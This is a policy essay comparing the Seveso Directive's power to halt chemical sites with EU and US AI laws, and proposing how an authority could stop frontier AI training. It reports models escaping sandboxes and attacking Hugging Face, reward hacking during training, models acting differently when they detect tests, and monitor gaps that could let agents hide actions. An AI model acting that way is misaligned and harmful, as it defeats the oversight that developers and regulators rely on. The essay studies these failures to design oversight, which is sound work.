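On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission did not have the full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies sometimes did not know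 what their agents were doing. If so, better reporting rules will not be enough, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. These would probably concern fines, the only kind of proceedings that the implementing regulation provides for. The Commission would send its preliminary findings to each company, which would have at least 21 days to reply. The Commission can request a restriction or a recall without opening proceedings, but it had apparently not done so by then.

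Four months is too short to call the Commission reluctant. Most Seveso authorities go years without prohibiting anything, and requests for information are a normal first step. The planned proceedings will be a better test, because the companies will presumably argue that the Act does not cover what happened.

### The American laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. If a developer breaks the law, for instance by not following its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

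SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models, which the AI Act may not. The developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from that use, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. But SB 53 gives no official the power to order the developer to stop, however serious the finding.

New York came closer to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even the original version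 was not equivalent to Article 19, because it placed the duty on the developer rather than on an official.

Illinois has also legislated, in SB 315, whose penalties and enforcement powers need not match those of the other two states.

At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Departing from it is not in itself illegal, so an official who wanted to stop a model would need legal authority from another source.

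A federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced AI systems unless they take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. Like the British rule for new upper-tier sites, the bill would require the company to be examined before it starts, but a bad result would not by itself stop the company from going ahead.

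### Article 19 and the AI laws compared

| | Article 19 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | All or part of a site, in use or about to start | A model's availability on the EU market; possibly its development | Developers' documents and reports |
| Trigger | Seriously deficient measures, or missing documents | "Where necessary and appropriate"; for mitigation measures, serious concern after an evaluation; for urgent orders, an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage | None for a halt; a violation can lead to a penalty |
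| Duty or discretion | Duty for seriously deficient measures, discretion for missing documents | Discretion | No power to order a halt |
| Inspection access | Regular site inspections | Access to the model on request, including weights and source code | Published frameworks, incident reports and, in California, summaries of internal risk assessments |
| Appeal | Guaranteed to the operator; national law chooses the body | EU courts for decisions and fines; less clear for a request | The developer can defend itself in court against a penalty |
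| Restart | Left to national law | No rule on lifting a restriction | No halt to lift |

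## What a prohibition power over frontier AI would need

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York clearly let an authority stop a training run, or stop a developer from using a model internally. A law that did so would need much the same things as a Seveso authority needs to close a tank:

- something it can stop, preferably in parts, since Hungary's order against one leaking tank survived in court and its closure of a whole plant did not;
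- a known operator, which Seveso authorities get from compulsory notification;
- a standard against which inspectors can find safety measures deficient;
- inspectors with access and skill, because the operator's own account may be wrong;
- evidence that survives an appeal;
- a safe way to stop, which the ICMESA plant lacked when workers left a hot reactor over the weekend;
- conditions for restarting, so that the company does not decide alone;
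- a rule on whether the authority must act or may choose.

An AI developer could meet a few of these requirements more easily than a chemical company can. The standard is the hardest, because nobody has settled which safety measures are adequate for a frontier model.

### What an order could stop

An order could cover a training run, a model's use inside the company, its access to tools such as a web browser, or its release to the public. A power over release alone would miss much of the danger. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI reported two cases of misbehaving models within about a week in July 2026, and both involved internal models that the public could not use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

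Tool access is the closest match to the "part" of an installation in Article 19. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided which jobs could safely resume, one by one. An authority could order the same restriction. Researchers could still question the model and study its answers, but the model could not act on anyone else's computer.

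Stopping a training run is also much safer than stopping a reactor, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can return to one later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of work on its Mythos Preview model in February. The model was going through reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for completing tasks, and had found ways to earn them without doing the tasks. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier copy. Stopping can also be quick. OpenAI says it can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of deciding to (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026).

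American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, publicised by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But an order to stop all use of a company's models could do harm. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, so such an order might disable its own defences. Researchers also have to run a misbehaving model to find out why it misbehaves. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. An order could give that work similar priority by exempting it.

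Operators are easy to identify, at least for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, compared with about 11,000 Seveso establishments. The operator is harder to identify when a developer lends its model to someone else for testing. The 2026 incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place in a third party's test environment, which had internet access by mistake. The developer is probably the better choice of operator, since it decides whether to hand over a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to rules on isolation and monitoring.

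### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a chemical tank, a model's weights are files that can be copied, so an order to stop work in one data centre achieves little if the company can continue from a copy in another. The order would have to bind the company wherever the weights are, and forbid it to pass them to a subsidiary or contractor. No order can recall weights that the developer has already published, so for openly released models the power is useful only before release.

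Unlike a refinery, training can also move abroad. The problem is worse for the EU because most leading developers are American. The EU could refuse to let a company sell a model unless inspectors had seen how the company trained it, but a developer willing to give up European customers could keep training models. An effective power over training would have to come mainly from the United States, or from an agreement that includes it.

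A relief valve has a well-established design pressure and behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. OpenAI tells developers to look for this in its training guidelines. Good results in an inspector's test are therefore weaker evidence than a good pressure reading. Even a developer with full access can miss a serious problem. After its summer incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and called the field "unsettled science".

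The number of prohibitions would probably also differ. At the Seveso rate of about one prohibition per 660 establishment-years, a regulator of five developers would issue one order every 132 years. Yet OpenAI alone stopped frontier training twice in about two months. A company may pause out of caution, so these pauses do not prove that its measures were seriously deficient each time, but they suggest that a duty like Article 19's would apply to AI developers far more often than to chemical sites, most of which follow settled engineering practice.

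### A standard to inspect against

A prohibition power could start from developers' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" a model's risks during development if the model reaches the framework's Critical level. A model reaches that level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

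This threshold measures how dangerous the model is. In Seveso terms, it corresponds to the tonnes of chlorine on a site. It does not measure whether the safeguards are good enough, which OpenAI judges itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written with EU and Californian law in mind, covers models in internal use only in some cases. An authority that relied on it might have no benchmark for internal use, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

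A safety case would be a better basis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) based their proposal for safety documentation on liability rules in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

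*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 during its second pause, went further than most of the company's earlier commitments. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

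*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation for a training run covers alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem undermines the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

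These are good rules, and the Seveso Directive has no equivalent of the dissenting report, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. A legislature could adopt the rules almost unchanged and add an outside authority that can reject the safety case or check it on site. If the company then failed to carry out a measure it had promised, inspectors could prove this by comparing the safety case with the training systems, as they can in Romania.

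The law would need to set a minimum for what every safety case must include, so that companies couldn't simply promise less. Some of that minimum could come from the developers. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. An authority could require this of every developer, along with monitoring of all jobs that use tools, records that nobody can alter, and a time limit for answering alerts. Inspectors can check all four requirements without settling how to align a model.

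### Inspectors and proof

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which draws on emails seen by The New York Times. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously.

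If the two employees' warning had led to an inspection, as a serious complaint does under Seveso, the inspector could have asked for one list of all jobs that used tools and another of the jobs OpenAI was monitoring. The lists would have differed since, as OpenAI wrote in August, its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and use with tools. This is only one case, and the warning may have looked less important at the time than it does now. But an authority without access probably could not have discovered the gap.

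Inspectors' access to employees should not depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn and accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following procedure. The three say they acted within their responsibilities, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Whoever is right, other employees will probably be more careful about talking to outsiders. A legal right to speak to inspectors would protect them, and the company would not have to guess which disclosures are legitimate.

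Outside evaluators can supply some of the skill. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported on 23 September that OpenAI had also said it would let outside organisations assess safety during training.

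Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than an inspector who visits once a year, but they cannot order it to stop, and they may hesitate to annoy the company that lets them in. The law could require them to report serious findings to an authority, and only that authority would issue orders. The alternative is a government inspectorate, which the Institute for Security and Technology thinks could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors while there are so few developers. With five companies to cover, a government could afford to keep a small team at each.

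Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an inspector would need to be careful about citing a sentence in which a model plans to cheat. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It is easier to prove what the model did and whether the company's systems detected it. As in Germany, relying on technical evidence will leave some real dangers that an authority cannot prove.

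Ignored warnings would also make good evidence. At Anthropic, staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. (An environment is a set of practice tasks and the simulated computer on which the model attempts them.) A log of such warnings would serve the same purpose as an inspection letter that a chemical company failed to act on.

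### The pauses of 2026

Each developer chose what to stop and when to start again:

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, written by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Break-out tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
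| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November | More time to meet OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August | A new detector for escape attempts, and manual review of some environments |

OpenAI said it was slowing down in August because of the Hugging Face attack and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company concluded Astra might be Critical on the evening of 6 August and published that conclusion the next day. A White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra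 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A legal duty to notify would have required the company to give an authority the same information, rather than leaving that choice to the company.

The authority could then have forbidden any unmonitored job in which a frontier model used tools. OpenAI did roughly this itself, so in August an order would mainly have changed who decided on the restart. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August and announced this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also published results from simulations that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model run without production safeguards, attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but an authority should repeat such tests with its own scenarios, in case Astra had recognised OpenAI's.

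Three weeks after the restart, OpenAI had to stop again because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. An authority that had approved the restart would have had good reason to ask whether it was premature, and to examine more than that one error. The error alone does not prove that it was, since it may have been in a part of the system that the August work did not cover.

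During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way out that its monitors would also have missed. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. If an authority had ordered the stop, outsiders could have repeated the break-out tests before the restart. The more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has told about unauthorised activity by its agents, which are somewhat like a chemical plant's neighbours, could then have known that the systems had been checked.

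A prohibition power could discourage tests like these. They were the best available evidence that OpenAI's isolation had been weak, and they existed because the company looked for weaknesses. A developer that expected each discovery to lead to a closure might look less hard. The law could reduce this effect, though not remove it entirely, by making the tests compulsory and by treating flaws more leniently when a company found, reported and immediately contained them than when it hid them.

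OpenAI's November post gives only a general explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. An authority would need to know which standard the model had missed. It could then prohibit release until the model passed a specified test, so that the company could not release it just by changing its mind. As with chemical companies that stop voluntarily, the order would add little burden if the company was already doing what it required. The order would also have to address internal use, because employees can still work with an unreleased model.

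Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November post states that determinations "may" be reviewed with the advisory group. None of them has to answer to an outside authority before a restart or a release.

Anthropic's pause was narrower and looks more like a good prohibition order. It stopped training in higher-risk environments for unreleased models and let other training continue. Earlier in August, Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, while OpenAI paused. Differences between the two companies' safeguards may have justified their different decisions, but nobody else could tell without a common standard or an outside inspector.

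Anthropic had made an earlier stop in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could enter a training run, which is a sensible condition for restarting. But Anthropic disclosed the freeze on 31 August, more than four months after it began, and suspects that flaws the review missed contributed to the summer's incidents. An inspector in April could have asked to see the environments that staff had cleared as well as the ones they had flagged.

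### Duty or discretion

The best reason for a mandatory duty is the pressure on both developers and officials. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control the model, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. It is also heading for a stock market listing. A duty would give American officials, like those at the European Commission, a legal answer to pressure from the White House. It would also apply to every developer, which should make it easier for a company to stop if it fears being the only one to do so.

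An authority could avoid the duty to prohibit by making no finding. To prevent this, an AI law could require inspectors to state in writing after every inspection whether the measures are seriously deficient, and why, so that a false answer would be a visible breach.

An authority will sometimes order a halt wrongly. Frontier training is expensive, and OpenAI says that even its own stricter controls brought great cost and delay. But OpenAI already accepts a similar risk. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. An authority's mistakes could last much longer, so a developer should be able to get a court hearing within days. Saved copies of the model limit the loss from a halted training run. Recalling a public model should require stronger evidence,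 because its customers cannot recover the time they lose without it.

Regulators' lack of expertise is a more serious objection. If Anthropic's own auditors did not foresee severe misalignment, a government inspector probably wouldn't either. The objection holds for judgements about a model's inner tendencies, but it is much weaker for monitoring and isolation. METR and Redwood found real faults in those areas without working for OpenAI, and a competent engineer can easily spot a missing log or an open network connection.

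Opponents also argue that a country that halts its developers falls behind rivals abroad. The loss is small for stops as short as those of 2026, which give a competitor 11 days or two weeks. The worry becomes reasonable if the authority demands a solution that nobody has, such as proof that a model is aligned, because the halt could then last for years. An authority can avoid this by letting developers resume work under tighter isolation while the question remains open, as OpenAI did when it continued on a smaller scale in August.

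Most Seveso authorities seem to manage without written criteria for prohibiting operation, but they can rely on engineering norms to justify their decisions to a judge. An AI authority could not, so it would do better with a published list of failures that oblige it to act, such as the lack of an approved safety case, unmonitored tool use, missing records, or an automatic pause that does not work. It would have discretion over dangers outside the list.

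This partly reverses Article 19, which makes prohibition optional when documents are missing. The change is justified because a chemical site without a safety report still has valves that inspectors can test against known standards, whereas an AI developer without a safety case may have given them nothing to test against. Companies would concentrate on the listed items, so the discretionary power has to be usable in practice.

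Liability would encourage care, but it would not replace either power, because a court awards damages after the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the way to give a developer's other obligations consequences, although the principle still has to be turned into a workable standard.

### An order from finding to restart

Suppose a country has adopted such a law, and a frontier developer there is training a new model by reinforcement learning. In its safety case, the developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95 per cent of attempts to escape from the training environment, and that training pauses automatically if nobody answers a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

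Inspectors arrive on Monday 3 May 2027. They test the monitor on records of 200 invented escape attempts, of the kinds described in the safety case. It misses 80, when a monitor as good as the company claims would miss about ten. The inspectors also find three top-priority alerts in the logs that nobody answered for four hours while training continued. The model has not escaped, and the network has no open route to the internet.

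The company replies that one weak layer is not serious while the outer wall holds. That would be a fair argument about the monitor alone, since 95 per cent was the company's own figure and the law might not require so much. But the automatic pause did not work either, which is on the list of failures that oblige the authority to act. The authority asks the company to suspend the run at once and gives it until 6 p.m. to point out mistakes. It then issues an order, with reasons, that forbids three things:

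- training the model on tasks that involve tools;
- letting employees use the model with tools;
- moving the weights, or continuing the work from a copy elsewhere.

The company may store the model, prompt it without giving it access to tools, and test repairs in a sealed environment with an inspector present. It must keep its monitoring and logs running. Its public models have separate safeguards, so customers notice no change.

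On Thursday the company appeals and claims that the inspectors' examples were unrealistic. The order stays in force during the appeal. Before the hearing, the authority repeats the test with 100 examples chosen by the company's engineers, and the monitor misses 37. The court upholds the order but lets employees use the model to write code on machines with no network connection, because the authority can't explain what danger this would pose.

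The company applies to restart on 24 May. It has retrained the monitor, repaired the automatic pause, and found that the three alerts went to an employee who had changed jobs. The authority has ten working days to decide. It tests the monitor on 300 new examples and allows at most 20 misses. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of examples on average would pass more than nine times in ten, while one that catches 90 per cent would pass about 3 per cent of the time. The monitor misses 12. The inspectors also leave a test alert unanswered in each of the company's four data centres, and training fails to pause in one of them.

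On 7 June the authority lifts the order for three data centres. It lifts the rest of the order a week later, after the fourth data centre has passed. It publishes its reasons so that other developers can check whether their own alerts go to someone who still has the job, but leaves out details that would help an attacker.

The order would have been much harder to write if the monitor and the pause had worked but inspectors had found that the model's answers changed when it appeared to detect a test. Nothing on the list would cover this. The authority could use its discretion, but in court it would have to explain how much of this behaviour is dangerous, and the company could call experts who disagree. It might do better to issue a narrower order, for example one that denies the model access to the internet and to its successors' code until the company can explain why the answers differ.
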